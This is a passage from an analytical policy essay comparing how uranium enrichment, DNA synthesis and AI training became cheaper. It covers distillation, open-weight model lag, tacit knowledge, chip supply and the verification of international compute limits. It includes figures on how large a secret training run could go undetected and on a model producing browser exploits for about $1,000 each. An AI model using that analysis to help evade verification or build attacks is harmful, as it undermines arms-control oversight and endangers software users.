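*Copying other companies' ideas* helps somewhat more. Seven months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it from little more than an outline of its design. Their model scored 80 percent on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI roughly guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1. But large companies also copy ideas from small ones. And MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their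 final training runs, though they would need far fewer experiments if they could simply copy what worked.

Distillation seems to help the most. Without it, a developer would need several times more pretraining to match the distilled Qwen models on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts these results because they differ so much and come from two narrow tests. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It concludes that compute matters most, though it calls its evidence limited and doesn't estimate what percentage of the progress each factor explains.

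Lambert also doubted that distillation was crucial in his response to Anthropic's February accusations. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges might have totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably.

Both assessments came before Anthropic reported the much larger numbers in September. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the low end of Lambert's range, the total would be about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 75 times the 20 billion that Lambert's team used to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. Alibaba wouldn't have gained 75 times as much, because extra data of the same kind becomes less useful as it accumulates. But Epoch AI and Lambert may have underestimated the effect.

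ByteDance offers a rough comparison because its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performs poorly for the compute it took. That would be consistent with the effects of a ban, although one company's model could be inefficient for many reasons.

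A better test may be coming. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new protections cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. If that reduction is real and lasts, and other American companies match it, Chinese developers that depended on distillation should start to fall further behind.

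### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

A distilled model can outperform the model it learned from, at least for a while. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to internal distillation from Opus. Good data and quick revisions made up for Sonnet's smaller size. But Anthropic owned both models and could choose its data freely.

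A competitor distilling the leader's model can collect answers only once that model is available. Epoch AI points out that the competitor must then train its own model, perhaps for three months, while the leader keeps working. The leader can also keep its best model private. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Even so, Epoch AI thinks that catching up by distillation could make it easier for a competitor to move ahead later with original work.

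Kimi K3 may be an example of a model outperforming the models it was distilled from at one task. It was the first open-weight model to top Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of how well models program websites, where it beat the closed American models. It is an example only if American officials are right about its origins; if Moonshot is right, distillation doesn't explain its success. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and strongly criticized K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

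K3 also cost far more than $21 to develop. It has 2.8 trillion weights, almost 90 times as many as s1, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips as well as distillation. So even by the American government's account, a company that wanted to match the leaders still needed a lot of hardware.

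## Running a trained model on little hardware

Moonshot needed a lot of hardware to train Kimi K3, but running the model takes far less. The company published the weights in July 2026. The easiest way to run them is on one server with eight of the latest data-centre chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models.

Other large models also take far more chips to train than to run. *The Closing Window* says a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, while a few can run one copy. The French company Mistral trained its Large 3 model on about 3,000 Nvidia chips, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*, and the company says one server with eight older chips can run it.

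Mistral's next model, Large 4, has a trillion weights and took about two months to train on 4,000 newer chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had put the weights online by the end of October. Anyone who downloads them gets the trained model without needing the 4,000 chips or the two months of training.

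### Why answering takes less than learning

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third as many as training. The difference in the number of tokens is much larger. A long answer might contain 5,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion, so training it took as much computation as writing about 11 billion long answers. A developer who wants to finish training in a few months has to divide the work among thousands of chips, but one user's questions take too little computation to require that.

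The user's main constraint is memory, because the hardware has to hold the whole model. AMD (2026) puts K3's weights at about 1.56 terabytes, about 50% more than the one terabyte *The Closing Window* gives for the largest open models. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to Moonshot's model card, but the next token may need different ones, so all the weights have to be loaded. AMD tested K3 on eight of its own chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them.

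A server like this draws roughly 15 kilowatts. Union Carbide expected a small centrifuge plant to need four megawatts, enough to run more than 250 of these servers. The model itself fits on a portable hard drive, which is one reason governments would struggle to prove to each other that they had deleted a dangerous model.

Serving a model to the public takes much more hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for K3, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, because larger groups of closely connected chips run it more efficiently. A company with millions of customers fills data centres with such groups. Inference therefore has a small footprint only for someone who needs a few copies of the model and doesn't mind running them inefficiently.

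### Smaller models with the same scores

An eight-chip server still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Smaller models can run on a good laptop, and they have improved quickly, partly because developers distil larger models into them.

*Small models, big threats*, a RAND study (Puri, 2026), measured this improvement using results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests, then took all the models that had beaten a certain average by a given date and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

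The target was modest, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 percent. The study is dated January 2026, but Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the tenfold fall probably took place mostly in 2024.

Puri, like Epoch AI, worries that developers tune models to well-known tests, in which case a high score doesn't guarantee a useful model. The trend was similar on each of the six tests, so no single test explains the result. But all six were public, so developers could have tuned their models to any of them.

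The study's other main finding is that a limit on computing power low enough to prevent several kinds of misuse would also stop some ordinary uses of AI. Some governments apply rules only to models or chips above a certain amount of computing power, and they could respond to better small models by lowering that limit. Puri estimated the computing power each kind of misuse would need and compared it with five ordinary workloads: recognizing objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customers' phone calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Every ordinary workload needed more than any of the misuses.

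This comparison depends on the choice of workloads, and many businesses use AI for much lighter work. But a few important heavier uses would make a low limit on computing impractical. Puri also assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for the misuse, and concedes that nobody has fully proved this. Limits on computing could still hinder harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

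### How far public models lag

A new ability usually reaches the public first in an open-weight model that needs a server, and later in one small enough to run on a home computer.

Epoch AI measured the first delay using an index that combined many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better, meaning that any lead might be due to chance. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Under a stricter standard, the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one.

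Other estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for cybersecurity and for a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a cybersecurity result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

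| Source and subject | Published | Delay behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, combined index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
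| Epoch AI, models that fit on one gaming chip | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI's four-month average is slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. The gap widens when a leading company releases a model and narrows when an open-weight one catches up. In July, K3 finished just behind the best closed models on many tests, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Mozilla reports that the gap on Epoch AI's index was five points by 1 September, compared with an average of eight earlier in the year.

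The true delay is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't tune them to, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that open models may score too low on private tests, because researchers often run them through outside companies that may run them badly. Even doubling the four-month estimate would give a delay of only eight months.

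AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, much as Heim and Pilz describe their critical period. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. By mid-October, Epoch AI put Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, in March or April. Defenders may therefore have had little more than half a year before open-weight models began to catch up with the April models.

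The estimate for home computers is the oldest in the table, and both small and large models have changed a lot since. It assumed one top gaming chip, which cost under $2,500. The best models that fit on the chip were about seven months behind the best models overall on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The gap may be smaller on the tests because of the same tuning to well-known tests, which Epoch AI thinks is more common among small models.

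### Models that reason for longer

A model running on a small machine may not be able to do everything it can do in a data centre. Reasoning models do better when they write more before answering, and every extra token takes computation. K3 has three settings for reasoning effort, and all its published scores come from the highest. A single server can also run K3 at that setting, but it will finish far fewer tasks a day than a data centre.

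Long reasoning also takes up memory. Epoch AI's calculation for a gaming chip is

memory = weights + cache + overhead,

where the cache holds the model's working notes on the text so far. The chip has 32 gigabytes. Epoch AI allowed about 7 for the cache, enough for roughly 8,000 tokens, and 2 for overhead. That left about 23 gigabytes, enough for 40 billion weights if the user stores each one in compressed form. But a reasoning model in 2025 could average 20,000 tokens per answer. The cache would then need about 16 gigabytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights. There are ways to shrink the cache, so this loss is partly avoidable.

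In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what would happen if developers improved their models mainly by using more computing for each task. He cites research suggesting that using ten times as much computing for an answer can help as much as three to ten times as much pretraining, although the gains often level off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies.

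Stolen or published weights would then be worth less, because whoever had them would still have to pay most of the cost of using them. Ord's scenario assumes that pretraining stops improving models much beyond the level of GPT-5. That now looks doubtful, since METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen faster in 2026 than before. Downloaded weights therefore probably still contain more of a model's ability than they would in Ord's scenario.

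Even so, the need for computing has grown. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the average answer from a reasoning model was getting five times longer each year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year. The price of a whole task may have fallen less if it now takes more tokens. A task whose reasoning needs a data centre this year may need much less hardware once a better model can do it in fewer steps.

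A thousand AI agents working at once need roughly a thousand times as much computing power as one, although a server can usually run several. *The Closing Window* suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with very heavy inference, the work may be possible only in large computing centres, which governments might already be monitoring. Ord points out, however, that inference doesn't need to happen in one huge data centre, as a big pretraining run does. Each site could therefore stay small even as the total footprint grew.

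Time can also substitute for hardware. If a job divides easily, one server can do in about six weeks what 1,000 servers would do in an hour. That is too slow for urgent or continuous work, such as monitoring a whole population, but not for a project that only has to produce a single result.

Ord makes an exception for people who need good results on only a few tasks. They can afford to spend heavily on each one, so longer reasoning gives them more models to choose from. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. At the $24 an hour that Karpathy paid for an eight-chip server, $1,000 buys about 42 hours.

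## What the cases share and where they differ

The footprint fell sharply in enrichment, DNA synthesis and AI, but for different reasons and at different speeds. Laser enrichment is the exception, since nobody has yet built a commercial plant.

| Case | First footprint | Later footprint | Years between | Main reason | What stayed scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment, from diffusion to centrifuges | 44 acres, 12,000 workers | The size of a school cafeteria, a few dozen technicians | 15 to 20 | Better process | Well-run research programmes |
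| Laser enrichment | A $2 billion programme that led to no plant | None yet; one licensed plant, on 322 acres | About 50 so far | None yet | Suitable lasers and people who can use them |
| A gene of 1,000 bases | $4,000 | $20 | 14 | Probably a better process | Laboratory skill |
| Training a model as able as GPT-2 | 32 devices for a week, $43,000 | One server for under two hours, $43 | 7 | Better methods, helped by cheaper chips | Very little at this level |
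| Obtaining Mistral Large 3 | About 3,000 chips to train it | One server to run a copy | None, once the weights were public | Reuse | Chips for running many copies |

The first row exaggerates the fall, because K-25 produced far more enriched uranium than the small plant would. The last row involves no technical progress. Running a model always took less hardware than training it, and publishing the model let other people skip the training.

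In both enrichment and AI, the biggest sites kept growing while the smallest workable ones shrank. Oak Ridge used more than seven times as much power in 1959 as at its wartime peak. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a lot of the hardware that could repeat their older work already belongs to others.

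### How the four explanations fare

Avoiding the pioneer's mistakes helps, but it saves too little to explain the reduction from K-25's 44 acres to the size of a cafeteria. Oak Ridge had mistakes and dead ends that later builders could avoid. According to the Nuclear Museum, K-25 was one-third complete before anyone had found a workable material for its barriers, and three organizations ran major programmes to look for one. Yet the next diffusion building was only about a third cheaper per acre. Union Carbide's 1964 estimates, which the National Security Archive published, imply that some knowledge of American work would save an advanced country three years out of eight.

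Later developers may be able to skip more of the first developer's work in AI than in the other cases, because the leading AI companies use much of their computing for experiments. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, which came out only months later. This explanation predicts an early drop like that, although DeepSeek also had good ideas of its own.

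A better process explains most of the fall in enrichment's footprint, and probably the sudden drop in gene prices after 2014, when companies seem to have switched to growing DNA strands on arrays. The compute AI needs may also have fallen partly in a few large jumps, which the steady yearly rates that researchers quote would average out. Of the 3,360-fold saving up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training text account for about 1,300-fold.

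Cheaper general tools did more to increase the number of groups that could repeat the work than to make the work smaller. A small centrifuge plant was possible by 1960, but Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier disappeared only in the 1970s and 1980s. By January 2026, training a model like GPT-2 was nearly 600 times cheaper. Cheaper chips contributed a factor of about 11, and better methods a factor of about 50.

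Reuse is where the cases differ most. It saves almost nothing in enrichment and nearly everything in AI.

### What each new user has to repeat

Suppose the first developer spends *F* to work out how to do something, *n* groups eventually share the result, and each group then spends *c* to use it. The average cost per group is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

When a centrifuge design spreads, more groups share *F*, but *c* stays large. Each government still has to build a plant, find uranium and run the machines for months, and it has to enrich more uranium for every additional weapon. Inspectors can measure that uranium. A thief who takes enriched uranium avoids the enrichment, but the owner may notice that some is missing.

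With a published model, *c* is small. Mistral used about 3,000 chips to train Large 3. If 1,000 groups download it, the training works out to three chips per group, and each group needs only enough hardware to run the model. Copying the model takes nothing away from the original, so an inspector has no stock to count. Every later user can benefit from the first developer's work, including people who could never have trained such a model.

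DNA falls between the two. Living cells can easily copy a correct sequence, so counting the product is nearly useless. But each laboratory still needs supplies and someone who can do the work, and a supplier can refuse to sell.

These differences also affect whether governments can undo a mistake. Libya could hand over its centrifuge parts. *The Closing Window* rates the spread of AI hardware as difficult to reverse, and both progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Ordinary training makes reversal even harder, because developers save many copies of a model during training and spread them over many chips.

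### How fast the falls were

According to the Nuclear Museum, K-25 cost $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars, about 325 times the $20 million that Kemp's small plant might have cost in 2014. Spread evenly over twenty years, a reduction of that size would be about 1.3-fold a year. Gene prices fell about 1.5-fold a year between 2003 and 2017, and the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell about 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. At the GPT-2 rate, a 325-fold reduction would take about six years.

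The yearly figure for enrichment is misleading, though, because most of the saving came at once, when Zippe's group got a centrifuge working. A government that had tracked the cost of diffusion plants through the early 1950s would have had almost no warning. Laser enrichment has been expected to bring savings for fifty years but has so far produced none.

AI probably moves faster partly because its experiments are quick. Zippe's group needed years to build and test its centrifuges, while Karpathy's AI agent found useful improvements in about two days. Other people could then download the improved code, whereas someone who reads about a better centrifuge still has to build one.

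### Whether a capability can become harder to repeat

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) still makes the best case against treating these falls as a law. It argues that making a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge. If weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors, the weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to redo much of the original work.

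Part of their evidence is that physicists badly misjudged the task. In a newspaper summary of the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people. Fifty years later, its designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that these didn't replace human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and many were retiring.

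The spread of the bomb also fits their argument. The Manhattan Project took three years. The Soviet Union took four, although the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American design. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie gives five years each for Britain and France, about nine for China and about ten for India. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and its first plan, in 1944, called for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 its programme employed more than 5,000 people, over 1,000 of them on the weapon itself.

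MacKenzie acknowledges that the dates don't isolate the difficulty of design, because most of these countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and some were in less of a hurry or had less money. The first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if every programme depended on skills found only at Los Alamos. Later steps could also get easier. The Soviet Union, Britain and China went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, though France did not.

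MacKenzie also considers whether purchased machines can replace skill. Digital computers now do calculations that once occupied whole teams, and many specialized instruments are on sale. Before 1991, Iraq had plenty of money, bought much of the equipment it wanted and collected the published research, but after some fifteen years it still had no nuclear weapon. MacKenzie thinks a shortage of skilled people was a large part of the reason. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also contributed, so Iraq's failure doesn't settle how much tacit knowledge matters.

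Some of what the first developer learned can't be lost in the same way. Everyone will still know that the bomb works, and that knowledge alone let the Soviet Union pursue fewer approaches than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that their findings don't rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly.

They have strong evidence that written instructions help later developers much less than outsiders expect. Their claim that the skill could disappear remains a prediction, because South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up, hasn't tried to build them again. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. In this view, a government must also dismantle the complex's materials and institutions, not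 just wait for its designers to retire.

Kemp's conclusions conflict with this less than they seem to. He wrote about enriching uranium, while MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about designing the weapon. The barrier Kemp thinks still matters is knowing how to run a research programme, which organizations learn by practice.

### Skills that fit in a file

MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy "in written documents or computer files". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can.

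Model weights don't fit this division, because anyone can copy the file even though nobody can write out everything the model has learned. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning that they implicitly represent rules that affect their behaviour. If that is right, a skill can be tacit and still be easy to copy. It can also outlast the people who first had it, as long as somebody keeps the file and a computer that can run it.

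The skill of training a leading model is more like the skill of designing a bomb. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists tacit knowledge, along with code and data, among the things a developer may need, and describes it as often very helpful and sometimes necessary. But its example is know-how about the Transformer that two researchers had already summarized in a paper. Much of what outsiders call tacit knowledge in AI may just be unpublished, in which case one employee could spread it by telling others.

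If every country stopped large training runs for a generation, some of this skill would probably fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of weapons design. The finished models would still work, and if they could do AI research themselves, the skill of making new ones would survive too.

AI might also supply the missing skill in other fields. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a language model can analyze an expert's decisions and describe the unstated reasoning behind them, helping beginners learn it. Older methods rely on experts to explain their own reasoning, which they often can't do well.

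In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) are more doubtful. They discuss gravitational-wave physicists who explained how they decided to ignore a fringe paper. Specialists develop such judgment largely by talking to one another, and Collins and Thorne argue that models cannot, or at least do not, learn from those conversations.

Both could be right, but about different kinds of skill. A doctor's diagnoses or a bank's loan decisions leave records that a model can be trained on, but a technician's hand movements usually don't. Nature's *The trouble with replication* describes Western scientists who matched a result only after they had greased a thread properly. The same editorial reports British researchers' suggestion that biology may be going the opposite way from nuclear weapons, with the relevant skills becoming easier to acquire.

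The trials with beginners show a similar split. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 69 percent of the people with AI learned to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could be due to chance, and AI made no clear difference to the whole sequence of tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that, on computer work, beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

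That last result undercuts MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument when the work is done entirely on a computer. Their argument is about how skill passes from one person to another, but if a model can do the task by itself, nobody has to learn it. The argument holds up much better for manual work that still requires trained people.

### Technologies that stayed large

Enrichment, DNA synthesis and AI attract attention partly because their footprints shrank, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Few people study why nuclear submarines stayed expensive. The United States launched the first one in 1954, and more than seventy years later only six countries operate them. Part of the reason is that a nuclear submarine has to be large enough to carry a reactor, weapons and a crew, however it is built.

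The historical record also has a bias in the other direction. If a government has built a very small enrichment plant that nobody has found, the known cases make the minimum footprint look larger than it is.

A fairer test would start from an old list of feared technologies and follow all of them. Bill Joy's 2000 essay comes close, because he named genetics, nanotechnology and robotics before anyone knew how they would turn out. DNA synthesis has since become cheap, but nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines that worried him most, in a facility of any size. The forecast for laser enrichment hasn't come true yet either. These cases are far too few to give a success rate, but they show that a smaller footprint isn't inevitable.

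Advanced chipmaking is the most important exception, because AI depends on it. *The Closing Window* notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

None of the four causes has done much to shrink these factories. Companies can easily copy a chip's design file, but it is useless without a factory that can make the chip. A new factory also needs experienced engineers, because much of the work is adjusting a very long series of steps until most chips come out without faults. Ordinary machine tools don't help much either. A good general workshop has nearly everything a basic centrifuge requires, but the machines that print chips have no other use and very few buyers, so no mass market brings down their price.

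No better process has replaced the present one either. *The Closing Window* describes chipmaking without a huge factory as speculative and unlikely in the near term, and notes that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Companies also have little reason to look for a process that works in a small factory, because a huge factory spreads its costs over millions of chips, and chips from a small one would have to sell for far more each.

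One objection is that chip factories are huge because they make the most advanced chips of the day. Older chips have become easier to make. By 2021 an American hobbyist, Sam Zeloof, was making simple ones in his parents' garage with a process comparable to Intel's in the early 1970s. So the usual shrinkage did happen for the simplest chips, but it took about fifty years. The chips that train leading models are far more complicated, and the machines that make them still come from very few suppliers.

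An observer in 1945 might have said much the same about uranium enrichment, but the Manhattan Project had given the centrifuge only a few years of work, mostly at one laboratory. Chipmakers worldwide have spent decades and enormous sums improving their processes without finding a small alternative. That doesn't prove there isn't one, but it is better evidence than anyone had about enrichment in 1945.

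AI's small later footprint therefore depends on a chip industry whose own footprint is still enormous. Karpathy's $43 paid for less than two hours on a server whose chips he could not have made, and almost no government could have made them either. Unlike a country that builds its own centrifuges, a country that trains its own models usually can't do without foreign suppliers. This dependence is weaker for older capabilities because chips last for years and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given model.

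## How long limits on AI training can be verified

A country that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips, and almost all of them come from a few factories. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore rely on tracking chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and centrifuges. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which can be sent by email, because they take up space, draw power and have to be shipped from a factory to a buyer.

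Governments would need a way to verify limits on AI training even if they all wanted them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an alarming incident persuades rival governments to restrict the size of new training runs. Each would still worry that the others were cheating, and a country that complied could fall behind one that secretly broke the limit.

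### A draft agreement, step by step

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of such a deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their agreement would stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead and would persuade or pressure other countries to join.

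Members would first accept two limits on the size of a training run. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to prevent developers from repeating the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and has been public since early 2025. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

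Governments would then have to find the chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for the Claude models, they would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster of the permitted size could break the main rule only very slowly.

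Scher and his co-authors don't trust owners to declare everything, since each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They propose that police and intelligence agencies compare sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders, and inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The draft still requires governments to find the old chips, although new ones will soon outnumber them. Even if inspectors have found 99 percent of the world's chips, the remaining 1 percent may be enough for a forbidden training run.

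Once the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors have to check how the chips are being used. They would begin with continuous physical access and try to determine whether each cluster was training a new model or running an existing one. Later, they might rely on tamper-resistant features in the chips for some of these checks. Inspectors would also confirm that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

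That last check matters because the agreement would also restrict research into better general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. A country caught cheating would face sanctions and, in an extreme case, attempts to disrupt its project.

The draft leaves the chips in existence, so a country that openly abandoned the agreement could begin training soon afterwards. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other governments perhaps a decade or more to respond, but it would also end most of today's uses of AI. Scher and his co-authors accept the shorter warning so that those uses can continue.

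### Thresholds in current law

Europe and several American states already have compute thresholds, but use them to decide which developers owe regulators or the public more information. None of the laws in this table bans a training run for being too large:

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, lower limit | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
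| Draft agreement, upper limit | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it | In force |
| California | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency disclosures | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Similar disclosures, with some additions | Takes effect in January 2027 |

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law more closely (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Both states define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also counts the compute used to train any earlier model that a developer modifies, which matters because fine-tuning alone can take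 little compute. Illinois has also passed a law on leading models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would apparently fall below the threshold in both states' definitions of a frontier model. Their developer would still have duties if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

The EU's lower threshold has the opposite problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission hadn't promised one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, nevertheless expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests,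 because regulators have too few staff to evaluate every model.

The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes this necessary (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*). It doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. A law meant for the few leading developers has to raise its threshold as their training runs grow, but an agreement meant to prevent a particular capability has to lower it, because that capability takes less compute every year.

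The gap is even wider for hardware. President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold for data centres that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at their theoretical maximum. The threshold in the draft agreement is 16 H100s.

### An estimate of the window

A short formula shows how long a limit of this kind might remain verifiable. Suppose a dangerous capability takes *C* operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*g*ᵗ. If *L* is the largest training run that would probably go unnoticed, the window closes when the requirement has fallen to *L*, which happens after

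*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*g*) years.

As an illustration, let *C* be 10²⁶ and *L* be 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy about 290 H100s for 100 days and draw around 0.4 megawatts, a tenth of what Union Carbide expected a small centrifuge plant to need. *C* is then 100 times *L*. The table uses three yearly rates from the range that researchers have estimated:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Window if *L* stays the same | Window if *L* grows 1.4-fold a year |
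|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

The last column accounts for improvements in chips. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every two years, a secret project with a fixed budget can perform about 1.4 times as many operations each year as it could the year before.

Nobody knows *C*, *L* or *g*, so these figures are not forecasts. For *C*, Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model, which is why they chose such a low limit. Even after somebody trains one, the public may learn only how much computation the first developer used, and a later developer who starts from an existing model may need far less. Caputo points out that a count of training operations also misses abilities that a model gains by reasoning for longer when people use it.

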